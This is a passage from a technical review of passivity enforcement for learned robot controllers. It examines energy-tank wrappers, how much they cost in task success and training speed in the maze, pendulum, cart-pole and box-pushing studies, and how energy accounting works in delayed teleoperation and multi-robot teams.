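*PaCo-VLA* stayed within the limits in every trial of both comparisons. It succeeded in 24.1% of trials in the first and 73.6% in the second. These results do not show that its model is better than $\pi_{0.5}$, because *PaCo-VLA* selects ready-made motions, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ has to generate the whole movement.

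### What they attribute to the model

The team tested whether the model's understanding of the scene mattered by changing its inputs while keeping the shield and the simulated robot the same. The system succeeded in 141 of 144 trials with the correct instruction and live images. It never succeeded when the team shuffled or contradicted the instruction, masked the image, named the wrong object, supplied outdated information or used random proposals.

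The shield therefore cannot complete these tasks by itself, and the system uses both language and vision. But a robot sent to the wrong object fails however well it sets its stiffness, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the model chooses stiffness. Similarly, in a simulated wiping task, a controller that set only mass, damping and stiffness completed all 144 wiping paths but matched the instructed target and wiping style in just 9 trials, compared with 140 for the full system.

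With random proposals, only 79.2% of trials stayed within the safety limits and about 30 of 144 exceeded a limit, even though every proposal passed through the shield. How well the shield limits contact force therefore depends on the proposals it receives.

The team ran 30 connector insertions with each of three controllers on a real six-joint arm. One controller had the same kind of shield but no information from the model.

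| Controller | Made contact | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Shield without the model | 16 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Energy tank | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| *PaCo-VLA* | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

*PaCo-VLA* also had the smallest final sideways error, 0.18 mm compared with about 0.62 mm for both alternatives. No trial with any controller exceeded the force thresholds for a warning or a stop.

After contact, the plain tank and *PaCo-VLA* both completed 90% of their insertions. Most of *PaCo-VLA*'s advantage over the tank therefore seems to come from bringing the connector to the right place, a task in which a model that reads images should help. The trials provide little evidence that its learned stiffness made the insertion itself more reliable. They also do not isolate the shield's effect on real hardware. Doing so would require running the same model proposals with the shield switched off.

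In a harder task, *PaCo-VLA* plugged in an electric-car charging gun in 17 of 30 attempts, while $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 4. The two systems differ in the model's outputs, the motions and the shield, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

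## What passivity enforcement costs in performance

To measure how much a wrapper reduces performance, researchers have to run the same policy on the same task with and without it and score both runs by the same rule. *PaCo-VLA* came close to this comparison for two policies in simulation and found almost no change in task success, but one of the policies almost never succeeded with or without the wrapper.

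Enforcing passivity can make the robot fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. It can also slow the robot down. The table wipe described earlier needs 5 W, so a flow limit of 2.5 W would double the time per table. If enforcement starts during training, the policy may take longer to learn. The effect of a command may also become unpredictable, because the wrapper scales or blocks commands when the tank is low.

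Zanella and colleagues note that passivity-based methods have a reputation for poor performance. They attribute this to how engineers design passive controllers, usually without optimising them for the task. Reinforcement learning does optimise for the task, and four recent studies combined it with energy tanks.

### A maze explored by touch

*Towards Passive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. A simulated seven-joint Franka arm moves its hand through a narrow maze that it cannot see, so it has to find the turns by touching the walls. Three loose balls lie in its way. The policy receives the hand's position and the force and torque at the hand, then shifts the target of an impedance controller by up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis and sets two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 N/m. A run fails if the contact force exceeds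 40 N.

Every version of the policy has some protection against high forces. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each proposed action, and a recovery policy takes over when the risk is high. The team trained both on 40,000 recorded steps of random movement, which included 1,363 violations.

The study compares four arrangements:

- No passivity: the policy trains and runs with only the force limit.
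- Wrapper only: the same policy runs behind an energy tank with a flow limit.
- Energy limits in training only: a training run also ends if the policy exceeds an energy budget or a flow limit, but nothing alters its commands.
- Both: a policy trained with energy limits runs behind the wrapper.

In *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the maze study, Zhang (2026) explains that only the arrangements with a wrapper can guarantee passivity. A policy that has learned to respect an energy limit may still exceed it in situations the training data did not cover.

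The wrapper was off during training. A wrapper is part of the policy's environment, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can cause the same action to have different outcomes.

### Success with energy limits in training

The experiments covered energy budgets from 4 to 10 J and flow limits from 0.3 to 0.7 W, with ten training runs per configuration, each using a different random seed. The policy without energy limits learned the maze first. Smaller budgets and stricter flow limits led to more violations and fewer completed runs, and the flow limits had the larger effect.

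A flow limit is hard to satisfy in this task. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 3 cm ahead pulls the hand with 30 N. A 0.7 W limit then restricts the hand to 2.3 cm/s, so the policy has to either use a lower stiffness or move the hand slowly.

After training, the team tested three seeds from each of four configurations, with 100 runs per seed. The same limits applied as in training.

| Limits in training and test | Success | Force violations | Tank violations | Failures without a violation |
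|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force only | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force, 8 J | 99.3 ± 0.9% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Force, 4 J | 91.3 ± 3.9% | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Force, 8 J, 0.7 W | 62 ± 40.1% | 0 | 7 | 107 |

The policies trained with 4 J failed 26 times, always because they used up the energy budget. The policy without energy limits had no budget to use up, so the gap between its 100% success rate and their 91.3% does not mean that the 4 J policies were worse at finding their way. The 8 J budget caused no failures.

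The flow limit had a different effect. Only seven of the 114 failures in the last row involved a violation. In the other 107, the robot broke no limit but didn't reach the goal, presumably because it moved too cautiously to finish in time. The reported mean and standard deviation fit scores of 98, 82 and 6 out of 100 for the three seeds, so two policies had learned the maze reasonably well and the third had hardly learned it. On this evidence, the flow limit reduced performance mainly by making training unreliable. With only three seeds, the average of 62% is a poor estimate of what another training run would produce.

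The number of successes during training was also a poor guide to how well the final policy performed. According to Zhang, the 4 J policies succeeded in fewer training runs than those with 8 J and a flow limit, but did much better after training. A tight energy budget delayed learning but did not prevent it, and longer training might narrow the remaining gap.

### Why the wrapper appeared to improve success

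In the deployment tests, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained policies with and without a wrapper that had a 6 J energy budget and a 0.5 W flow limit. They report that success improved significantly with the wrapper. This is surprising because a wrapper can only alter what a policy has already learned to do.

The difference comes from how runs were scored. Without the wrapper, a run failed as soon as the policy crossed an energy limit. The wrapper prevented such crossings, so only excessive force counted as a violation. The policy trained without energy limits regularly exceeded 0.5 W and therefore scored worst without the wrapper. The wrapper did not make this policy better at the maze, since it had already completed all 300 runs in the earlier test, which did not count energy.

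In a fairer comparison, the wrapper still barely reduced the success rate in this task. The policy without energy limits succeeded in every run, with or without the wrapper. The 4 J and 8 J policies also completed all or nearly all of their wrapped runs, with two force violations for the 8 J policies.

One reason is that when the tank is empty, this wrapper freezes the stiffness but leaves an ordinary impedance controller running. The policy can still move the target, so the hand can continue through the maze. The gate in the door-opening experiment, by contrast, removed all torque.

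This leniency weakens the guarantee, because moving a spring's target does work even at a fixed stiffness. At 300 N/m, a 3 cm shift from rest stores 0.135 J in the spring, and 45 such shifts add about 6.1 J, more than the starting budget. The flow limit still scales the torque, so an empty tank limits how fast the controller adds energy but not the total. A wrapper that enforced the budget strictly could reduce success more than this one did.

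Zhang reports that the 8 J policies finished slightly faster on average than the policy without energy limits, and used less energy. The 4 J policies and those with a flow limit took longer. Because all of these runs had the wrapper on, they provide some evidence of how training limits affected speed, but not of how much the wrapper itself slowed the robot.

### Three trials per policy on a real arm

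The team then ran the best policy from each configuration three times on a real Franka arm, without further training. The three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine trials. The policy trained without them failed one of its three trials, when it pressed too hard at a turn.

The wrapper was on during this failure. Zhang's thesis labels that policy as passivity-filtered in the energy plot and attributes its passivity to the wrapper. The trials therefore compare training with and without energy limits, both behind a wrapper. The failure also shows that a robot can exceed a force limit while remaining passive.

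Twelve trials are too few to establish a difference. If all four policies were equally reliable, there would be a one-in-four chance that a single failure came from this one. Choosing the best policy from each configuration also hides how much success depends on the training seed. For the flow limit, the best of the three tested seeds probably succeeded in 98% of its simulated runs, and the worst in 6%.

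Both in simulation and on the real arm, the policy trained without energy limits drained the tank fastest and the 4 J policy drained it most slowly. The rates differed between the two because of real friction and modelling errors, so a designer should measure the energy budget again on the real machine.

### The tank level as hidden information

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what happens next. This is the Markov property:

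$$p(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)=p(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,\dots,s_1,a_1).$$

An energy tank can break the Markov property, which requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a motor-driven pendulum is at a certain angle and speed, and the policy asks for 2 N·m. The motor applies 2 N·m if the tank has energy and nothing if the tank is empty, so the result also depends on how much energy the policy used earlier. Zanella and colleagues explain that most reinforcement learning algorithms then lose their proof of convergence to the best policy, and their long-term predictions can become less accurate.

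The algorithm learns an action's average value across tank levels. If an action leads to a total reward of 10 with a full tank and 0 with an empty one, and each case occurs half the time, the algorithm values the action at 5. This estimate is wrong in both cases, and the policy has no way to learn that it should save energy when the tank is low.

Zanella and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to include the tank's remaining energy in the state given to the policy, which they warn may require additional tuning. The second is to end the training episode when the tank runs empty and start a new one with a full tank, so that training never includes the motor switching off in the middle of a run. On a real robot, ending the episode would mean braking the joints.

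The second remedy is only partial, although they describe it as restoring the Markov property. It removes the sudden change in the robot's response, but whether an action ends the episode still depends on the hidden tank level. An action that uses 0.2 J ends the episode when 0.1 J is left but not when 5 J is left, and the policy still cannot tell these situations apart. Including the tank level in the policy's observations as well would solve this problem.

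Ending an episode when the tank is empty also restricts the choice of reward. If a policy loses one point per step and 100 steps remain, it can avoid losing 100 points by emptying the tank immediately. Zanella and colleagues therefore require rewards that are never negative.

The maze study followed neither recommendation. Its policy did not receive the tank level as an input, and its safety critic received only the contact force and torque and the proposed action. The critic could learn that stiffening the arm in a certain situation uses a lot of energy, but not that the tank was almost empty. The reward included a penalty at every step proportional to the distance from the goal, and any violation ended the run. Failing early could therefore reduce the total penalty, though the safety critic and a penalty for hard collisions discouraged it. Some of the slow learning in the maze may come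 from this training set-up rather than the energy limits, but the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

### A pendulum trained with a tank

Zanella and colleagues tested their second remedy on a simulated pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. The motor receives 50 torque commands per second. The reward is always positive and is highest when the rod is upright and still and the motor applies little torque.

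They first trained a policy without a tank and estimated its task energy from 100 episodes, as in the door experiment. They then trained a policy with a tank that held that much energy, and ended an episode whenever the tank ran empty. They trained five copies of each policy with different random seeds.

Both policies reached the same final return of almost 2,500, which appears to be close to the maximum, since each training round had 2,500 steps and the reward cannot exceed 1 per step. They also balanced the rod equally accurately. The policy trained with the tank moved more smoothly and used less energy, but it learned more slowly because training rounds that ended early disrupted its exploration.

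In return, the tank limited how much energy the policy used while it was still learning. At times, training without the tank used almost 50 times as much energy as training with it, because a tank caps the energy of each episode, whereas an untrained policy without one can push the rod back and forth until time runs out. This benefit would matter most on a physical robot, where violent exploration can break things.

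The pendulum is an easy case for the tank because the budget was large enough for a policy that had not been trained to save energy. The result does not show what would happen with half that budget. The designer also has to train one policy without a tank to set the budget for the second. To train safely on a real robot, the designer would need to train that first policy in simulation or find the budget another way.

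### A cart-pole with the tank level in view

Piccinelli and colleagues used the other remedy for the pole-balancing cart described earlier. Their policy takes the tank level as an input, and an episode continues even if the tank runs empty. The wrapper is off during training. Instead, the algorithm learns to predict the tank level and penalises the policy when the average predicted level is too low. The penalty grows for as long as that average stays too low.

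The policy only has to bring the pole and cart close to balance. A conventional controller, a linear-quadratic regulator, then takes over. It comes with a function $V(x)=x^\top Px$, which measures how far the state $x$ is from balance. The switch happens when $V$ falls to a threshold $\sigma$, and the policy's reward is

$$R=-\max(0,\;V(x)-\sigma).$$

For comparison, the team trained a policy with the same reward but without the tank level or the energy penalty. They also tested a conventional swing-up controller.

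In this case, the energy-aware policy learned slightly faster than the other policy over 600 episodes. The two did not differ significantly in the energy they used during training, so this method gave none of the protection during learning that the pendulum's tank provided.

In simulation, all three controllers balanced the pole. The energy-aware policy used the least energy and applied large forces only in the first second. The conventional controller moved the cart almost a metre from the centre, although the real guide is only 40 cm long.

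On the real machine, both learned policies again balanced the pole, but neither returned the cart to the centre. The energy-aware policy took less than three seconds to balance the pole, and the conventional controller took five. All three controllers eventually used the full 312 J, which had been ample in simulation. The team attributes the noisy motor commands to inaccurate estimates of the machine's properties, especially its static friction.

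In another run, a person repeatedly pushed the pole away from balance. The controllers recovered until a large push at 30 seconds, after which the tank ran empty. The wrapper then set the motor force to zero, and the system moved freely and did not return to balance. Piccinelli and colleagues count this as safe behavior, which is reasonable for an 80 g pole whose fall from upright releases about 0.17 J. However, the task failed completely, and the controllers could not resume balancing until somebody refilled the tank.

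The team also trained a policy to hold a simulated six-joint UR5 arm in a chosen position. The policy succeeded without emptying the tank, but the tank's initial state was 500, which corresponds to 125,000 J of stored energy, so the test gives little evidence of how much enforcement reduces performance.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Piccinelli and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to remove the cost in task success. It states that their combined controller always brings the system to balance. Close to balance, the argument rests on the standard theory of the regulator. Farther away, it relies on the policy being nearly optimal. The theorem uses a known bound on how much reward a learned policy $\pi_\theta$ loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

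$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected sum of future rewards, $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards, and $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can approximate the best policy. In the proof, this bound and the form of the reward imply that the policy eventually brings $V$ below $\sigma$.

That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the system starts at $V=\sigma+\epsilon$ and the policy keeps it there forever. The reward is $-\epsilon$ at every step, so the discounted sum is

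$$-\epsilon-\gamma\epsilon-\gamma^2\epsilon-\dots=-\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

No policy can have a return above zero, so this one loses at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and satisfies the bound. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound permits a loss of 10, which is exactly the loss from staying 0.1 outside the switching region forever. The policy counts as nearly optimal even though the regulator never takes over. A real pole would not stay still at an angle, but a policy could keep it swinging just outside the region with a similar loss.

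The bound also assumes that some setting of the network's weights comes close to the best policy, but training may not find that setting. And because the bound applies to an average over many runs, a policy can satisfy it and still fail from certain starting positions.

The proof also does not account for the wrapper. It assumes that the policy can always drive the system back when it is outside the switching region. With an empty tank, the policy cannot apply the force needed to do this, as the push at 30 seconds showed. At best, the theorem could hold for runs in which the tank never empties.

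Even the passivity result applies only while the learned policy is active, because the tank records energy only then. The regulator's commands do not pass through the tank, so the tank does not count the energy the regulator uses to hold the pole upright.

The remaining result is local. Once the state is close enough to balance, the regulator should keep it there. The estimate of how close it must be comes from checking randomly chosen points in the model, which gives good evidence but no proof. The experiments support the controller's performance better than the theorem does.

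### Whole movements and single steps

Wrappers interrupt some policies more often than others. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, from November 2025, compares two types of policy. One plans with movement primitives, which are smooth curves that a small set of weights can reshape. The other chooses a new hand velocity 100 times per second.

In simulation, a Franka arm learned to push small boxes across a table. The team trained a movement-primitive policy and a step-by-step policy, each with and without a tank active during training. The movement-primitive policy with a tank learned quickly and steadily, reached a high success rate and had the lowest peak power. Without the tank, it also learned quickly, but its performance sometimes dropped. The step-by-step policy with a tank learned more slowly and less consistently, and without one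 it was the least stable of the four. The tank seems to have made learning steadier in this task. The team reports this comparison as training curves and gives no final success rates.

The second task was a maze about one metre long, with bends and changes in height. Both policies had trained only in straight corridors. Each ran on a real arm with an energy tank and the same power limit.

| | Movement primitives | Step by step |
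|---|---|---|
| Success | 89% | 60% |
| Near-peak force | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Average progress within the time limit | 70% | 76% |

Both policies had a tank, so the 29-point gap shows how much two policies can differ under the same enforcement, not how much the tank reduces performance. The team believes that the tank often interrupted the erratic step-by-step policy and made it hesitant and inefficient. This is plausible, because braking also drains this tank, so a policy that keeps speeding up and slowing down drains it both ways. But the step-by-step policy made slightly more progress within the time limit, which does not fit the description of it as hesitant. The real maze tests did not include a run of the same policy without the tank, which would have settled the question.

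Power exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time, or for almost half a second in 20 seconds, even though the tank was supposed to enforce that limit. The wrapper calculates power from the force that the controller commands, while the overload figure uses the force measured at the wrist, which can be much higher when the hand hits a wall. The robot therefore lost performance to the wrapper even though the power limit did not always hold at the point of contact.

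### Training with the wrapper on or off

The studies used different tasks and algorithms, so their results are not directly comparable. Their training methods still suggest where the performance loss in learning comes from.

| Task | Tank during training | Policy sees tank level | Breaking a limit ends the run | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze by touch | Monitors only | No | Yes | Slower, and unreliable with a flow limit |
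| Pendulum | Enforces | No | Yes | Slower, with the same final return |
| Cart-pole | Monitors only | Yes | No | Slightly faster |
| Box pushing | Enforces | No | Sometimes | Steadier |

Learning was clearly slower in the two studies that always ended a run when the policy broke an energy limit. This is probably because an untrained policy wastes energy, and if its runs end after two seconds, it rarely gets far enough to discover the goal. In the cart-pole study, runs continued after the tank was empty, and learning did not slow down. But that study also included the tank level in the policy's observations, so either choice could explain the result.

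A designer who trains a policy in simulation can let it break energy limits and learn from the consequences, then add the wrapper before the policy controls a real machine. But the policy is then never trained with the wrapper's interventions. If the wrapper intervenes often, the policy will face situations it has not learned to handle.

Training on a physical robot, however, requires passivity enforcement from the first episode, because early exploration is the most dangerous part. It would be sensible to include the tank level in the policy's observations, start with a generous energy budget and reduce it as the policy improves. None of the four studies tested such a schedule, and all of them trained their policies in simulation.

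### Costs that remain unmeasured

The most useful missing measurement is how success changes with the budget. Zhang and colleagues tested their wrapper at only one setting, 6 J and 0.5 W. A designer who wants a strict limit needs to know whether success stays near 100% down to 3 J and then collapses, or declines gradually. The existing maze policies would be enough for this test if the wrapper enforced its budget strictly and the score counted only completed mazes and excessive force.

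The studies also don't show how the wrapper affects run time. The maze study reports run times only with the wrapper on, and the cart-pole study compares different controllers. A wrapper that preserves every success but adds 20% to each cycle could still be too slow for a factory. None of the studies reports how often the wrapper changed a command, or by how much, though software can log this easily.

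The studies also did not measure how much time interruptions take up over long periods. A person has to check and restart the robot after every false alarm. If this takes ten minutes each time, the three false alarms a day estimated earlier for a door-opening robot would take up half an hour a day.

All four studies used energy tanks. A passivity observer with a damper may affect a learned policy's performance quite differently, because the observer starts without an energy budget and the damper can chatter at low speed. The tasks were also fairly simple (a maze, a pendulum, a pole and a box), and the policies read positions and forces. A policy that works from camera images may perform badly when the arm stops following its commands, since the images will then differ from those in its training data. Measuring this would require running such a policy on a long task with several energy budgets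 and recording what it does after each intervention.

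## Connecting a wrapped policy to other automated controllers

Each of those policies was the only automated controller in its experiment. In deployment, a robot may grip a part that another robot is holding, or take its targets from another company's planning software. If every controller has a wrapper, the sum of their energy budgets limits the whole group. That limit holds only if every interaction passes through a monitored port, the links add no delay or scaling, each partner is passive or wrapped, and the product of the signals at each port is physical power.

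### The sum of the budgets

Suppose $N$ controllers drive one assembly of passive equipment, such as several arms that hold the same panel. Let $V$ be the energy stored in the arms and the panel together. Controller $i$ starts with a budget $E_i$, has received refills $G_i(t)$ by time $t$, and has put a net energy $W_i(t)$ into the equipment through its motors. The equipment is passive, so its energy can rise only by what the motors put in:

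$$V(t)-V(0)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i(t).$$

Each wrapper keeps $W_i(t)$ at or below $E_i+G_i(t)$, apart from the small overdraft of a sampled gate. Therefore

$$V(t)\;\le\;V(0)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(E_i+G_i(t)\big).$$

Lossless links neither add nor remove energy, so the parts may be joined in any arrangement. As Califano and colleagues note, the energy of such a network is the sum of the energies of its parts. The bound also holds for any set of policies, even ones that work against each other.

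But the bound grows with the number of controllers. If a 10 kg part receives all the energy, one arm with 50 J can bring it to 3.2 m/s, and four such arms can bring it to 6.3 m/s. To keep the total at 50 J, the designer would have to give each arm 12.5 J, which may be less than its task energy. Flow limits also add up, so four limits of 6 W allow 24 W.

Refills raise the bound further. If each of the four arms receives ten refills of 50 J, the total comes to 2,200 J. The earlier rule, which refills a tank only until the tank and its arm together hold 50 J, no longer helps much, because each supervisor replaces the energy its arm has passed to the shared panel. A supervisor for the whole group would have to count the panel's energy too. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning adjusts a tank's size to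 the task. With several such learners, the group's limit would depend on their uncoordinated decisions.

The sum does not limit where the energy ends up, either. If arm A pushes the panel while arm B brakes it, and both have two-way tanks, energy moves from A's tank to B's. Suppose a designer gave B only 1.6 J because people work next to it. If 10 J moves over from A, B can release 11.6 J. A cap on B's tank prevents this, as does a one-way tank.

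The group can also oscillate until the tanks run out of energy. Suppose two policies hold the same part and each reacts a little late to the other's corrections, so the part swings 5 cm to either side once per second. With damping of 20 N·s/m, the swing dissipates about 1 W. Two-way tanks with budgets of 50 J each can sustain it for 100 seconds. One-way tanks would run out sooner because they recover no energy when the motors brake. The energy bound holds throughout, but the swinging may still ruin the part.

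### Energy that bypasses the account

Measuring energy at the motors also accounts for interactions between policies that observe each other through cameras or exchange messages. These signals only change what each policy commands, so any resulting energy still leaves through the motors, where the tank records it.

The bound fails when no account covers some actuator or port. In the teleoperation system of Langella and colleagues, the tank guards only the port that faces the operator. They contrast this with classic designs that constrain both sides, and cite a time-domain passivity method as a precedent for guarding only one side. If a second robot held the object that the four-legged robot was carrying, the sum would omit the four-legged robot's motors.

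The energy accounting in *PaCo-VLA* does not count the work done by moving the reference, so two robots using it could push a crate together without draining either tank. Mobile bases, grippers and powered tools need their own energy accounting for the same reason.

### How a late signal creates energy

Two touching objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other at every instant, but a communication link delays those forces. If an operator moves a control handle at 0.1 m/s, the remote hand might repeat the motion 90 ms later against a spring of 100 N/m, and the contact force then takes another 90 ms to come back. The operator feels the force for where the handle was 180 ms earlier, 18 mm from its current position.

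If the operator pushes in by 5 cm and turns back at once, the force is too weak on the way in and too strong on the way out. The operator puts in about 0.05 J and gets back about 0.20 J. Without delay, both amounts would be 0.125 J. For a speed $v$, a depth $d$, a stiffness $K$ and a round-trip delay $\tau$ with $v\tau<d$, the surplus is

$$E_{\text{gen}}=K\,v\tau\,(2d-v\tau),$$

or about 0.15 J here. The remote spring returned exactly what it received, so the link created the whole surplus. The sampled virtual wall generated energy in the same way, but a network delay can be hundreds of times longer than a sampling period.

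Scaling can also break the balance. If the remote arm copies the operator's speed but multiplies the force by five, it delivers 5 J for every joule the operator puts in. When the factor is constant and known, the designer can still prove stability by dividing the remote side's energy by five before adding the two sides. The limit on the remote side, in real joules, is then five times the operator's. If the factor changes during contact, the operator can get back more energy than they put in. For example, at a factor of five, the operator puts in 1 J to compress a remote spring, and the spring stores 5 J. If the software then switches the factor to one, the operator gets all 5 J back.

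### Observers that tolerate delay

The two-port observer described earlier adds the energy at both ends of a teleoperation system. Artigas, Vilanova and colleagues showed in *Time Domain Passivity Control-based Telepresence with Time Delay* that this approach is no longer valid once the link has a delay, because the sum needs the power at both ports at the same moment and neither computer has both values in time.

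Ryu, in *Stable Teleoperation with Time Domain Passivity Approach* (2008), explains a version that avoids the problem. Each port keeps two running totals, one for energy that has flowed into the system and one for energy that has flowed out. Each side sends its inflow total to the other, which uses damping to keep its own outflow below the latest total it has received:

$$E^{\text{out}}_{\text{remote}}(k)\le E^{\text{in}}_{\text{operator}}(k-D_1),\qquad E^{\text{out}}_{\text{operator}}(k)\le E^{\text{in}}_{\text{remote}}(k-D_2),$$

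where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the delays in the two directions.

The method works because an inflow total can never fall. If the operator has put in 3 J but the latest message reports 2.8 J, the remote side may release only 2.8 J. A late or lost message can only make the limit stricter than necessary, because the remote side keeps using the older total until a newer one arrives.

Ryu tested this on two PHANToM haptic devices connected through a wireless internet link, with a virtual spring of 100 N/m coupling their positions. The round trip averaged about 180 ms and reached 275 ms, and the link lost almost a third of the packets. Without the dampers, the operator's device oscillated in free motion, and the remote device began to diverge after 3.7 seconds. With them, both free motion and hard contact were stable, although the damper's output was noisy.

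The rule is stricter than passivity requires, because it assumes that energy leaving at one port came in at the other. Suppose the remote arm presses against a rigid wall while the operator stretches the virtual spring by 5 cm. The operator puts in 0.125 J, which a real spring would return on release. But the remote arm has not moved, so no energy has entered at its port, and the damper on the operator's side blocks the rebound. The operator feels a firm wall suddenly go slack. In Ryu's contact test, the damper on the operator's side came on at the end of the contact.

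Ryu, Artigas and Preusche (2010) extend the method in *A passive bilateral control scheme for a teleoperator with time-varying communication delay*. They place a virtual mass and spring between the operator's device and its damper to filter out sudden changes in force. Their passivity condition does not depend on the length of the delay, its variation or the number of packets lost, and they state that it holds even during a communication blackout.

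### Sending energy in packets

*Bilateral Telemanipulation With Time Delays* (Franken, Stramigioli and colleagues, 2011) handles the task and the energy accounting in separate layers. The upper layer calculates the forces that would make teleoperation feel realistic, using any method the designer chooses. The lower layer has an energy tank on each side and limits those forces to what the tank can supply. The layers communicate over separate channels, so energy messages contain nothing about the desired motion. A neural policy could replace the upper layer without changes to the lower one.

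*Bridging the gap between passivity and transparency*, an earlier conference paper by Franken, Stramigioli and colleagues (2010), describes how energy moves between the tanks.

1. The sender subtracts an amount of energy from its own tank.
2. It sends a packet that states this amount.
3. The receiver adds the amount to its tank when the packet arrives.

Energy in transit counts towards the total, although it is in neither tank. Delaying a packet creates no energy and losing one destroys energy, so neither violates passivity. A duplicated packet would create energy, so the receiver has to recognise and discard copies.

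In the example from Franken and colleagues, the operator supplies the energy. When the tank on the operator's side falls below its desired level, a mild damper resists the operator's hand and refills the tank. Each tank sends a fixed fraction $\beta$ of its energy to the other in every control period, so the two levels converge. If a tank at 1 J sends 1% every millisecond over a link with a delay of 100 ms, another joule is always in transit in that direction. Franken and colleagues acknowledge that the energy in transit can become large with long delays.

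The steady transfers make the remote robot reduce its force gradually if the link fails. When the robot is gripping something, the grip does no work, so an ordinary tank would stay full and the robot could go on squeezing. This tank keeps sending energy and receives none, so its level falls. The software ties the largest permitted force to that level, so the grip loosens. In a simulation with a one-second delay, the link was cut while the remote arm was pressing on a wall. The arm moved smoothly to a position where it applied no force, and it followed the operator again when the link returned 18 seconds later.

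That simulation used arms of 0.1 kg and a desired tank level of 0.01 J, at which the rule allows a force of only about 0.45 N. The 2011 article adds experiments and addresses hard contacts and relaxed grasps as well as delay. In *Direct Force-Reflecting Two-Layer Approach for Passive Bilateral Teleoperation With Time Delays* (2018), Heck, Saccon and colleagues tested a later two-layer design against stiff aluminium with a 300 ms round-trip delay. *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021) uses tanks on both sides of the communication link and transfers energy only if the sending tank contains it.

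Packets can also keep the summed budget from growing with $N$. A supervisor could create 50 J once and let the controllers pass it among themselves. The total would stay at 50 J no matter how many controllers joined or how slow the links were.

### Partners with their own power supply

If one partner is active and has no wrapper, its term in the sum has no limit. The robot's damping can absorb a known amount of power from such a partner, but a machine connected to the mains can easily supply more. For example, a conveyor that pushes a part against a wrapped arm with 50 N at 0.1 m/s delivers 5 W, while damping of 20 N·s/m removes only 0.2 W.

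If the arm holds that speed steady, its motors have to absorb the remaining 4.8 W. A two-way tank stores this energy, so after ten seconds it has gained 48 J, which the policy may then use for a sudden movement. A person pushing a robot can also fill its tank, but a conveyor can keep doing so long after a person would tire. Designers should therefore use a one-way tank or a low cap for robots that work next to active machines.

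*A Passivity-based approach for Stable Patient-Robot Interaction in Haptics-enabled Rehabilitation Systems* (Atashzar, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2016) addresses a system in which a delayed link and a non-passive environment may both supply energy. A rehabilitation system often has to help a patient move, so the designer cannot simply forbid the supply of energy. The paper's method, modulated time-domain passivity control, keeps such a system stable by controlling the energy at the interaction. When the partner is a machine, this approach lets a single well-designed wrapper compensate for the partner's lack of one, as long as the robot can dissipate energy as fast as the partner supplies it.

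### When one wrapper cuts off

A cut-off can disturb the other controllers, even though it never violates the summed bound, which holds for all commands, including zero. Suppose two arms carry a 10 kg panel and each supports 49 N. If one arm's tank runs empty and its gate removes all torque, the other arm suddenly has to hold 98 N. If it is too weak, the panel falls, and a fall from one metre releases 98 J that did not come from any tank. If it is strong enough but has to raise the sagging panel by 10 cm, it uses another 9.8 J. That drains its own tank sooner and can cause a second cut-off.

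A strict gate can also remove damping that the group depends on. Suppose one policy supplies 1 W that keeps a shared part swinging, and the total damping is 20 N·s/m, mostly from the other arm's controller. The root-mean-square speed settles at 0.22 m/s. If the gate's cut-off reduces the damping to 5 N·s/m, the same 1 W sustains 0.45 m/s. A gate that always lets braking commands through avoids this loss of damping.

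The problem also arises with filters that do not track energy. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026) considers subsystems whose dynamics depend on one another. Their original controllers keep the network stable, and a filter alters the commands as little as possible to keep each subsystem in its own safe set. In the standard form of this filter, the correction depends on the state of the whole network, and the paper assumes that a suitable correction always exists. An energy wrapper has information only about its own tank and port. A proof that a team's controllers work well together no longer applies once a wrapper changes one of their commands.

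A learned policy also cannot observe its partner's tank level, even when only 0.1 J is left, and it may have trained with a partner that always lifted its share. Wrappers could broadcast their tank levels, give warning before a cut-off and switch all the arms to a soft hold together. The warning depends on a communication link, but the energy bound holds even if the warning arrives late.

### Tanks in teams of robots

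Researchers have used tanks to coordinate robots as well as to restrain them. In *On the Use of Energy Tanks for Multi-Robot Interconnection* (2018), Riggio, Fantuzzi and Secchi observe that passive links limit how a team can behave. With an ordinary virtual spring, for example, a follower that is pulled towards a leader also pulls the leader back. Their tank allows any dynamic coupling between two passive robots while the pair stays passive. If the software applies forces $F_1$ and $F_2$ to robots that move at $v_1$ and $v_2$, the tank has to supply

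$$P=F_1^\top v_1+F_2^\top v_2.$$

If a 10 N force acts on the follower as it moves at 0.2 m/s and no force acts on the leader, the tank supplies 2 W and the follower no longer slows the leader. Riggio and colleagues validated their method in simulations and experiments.

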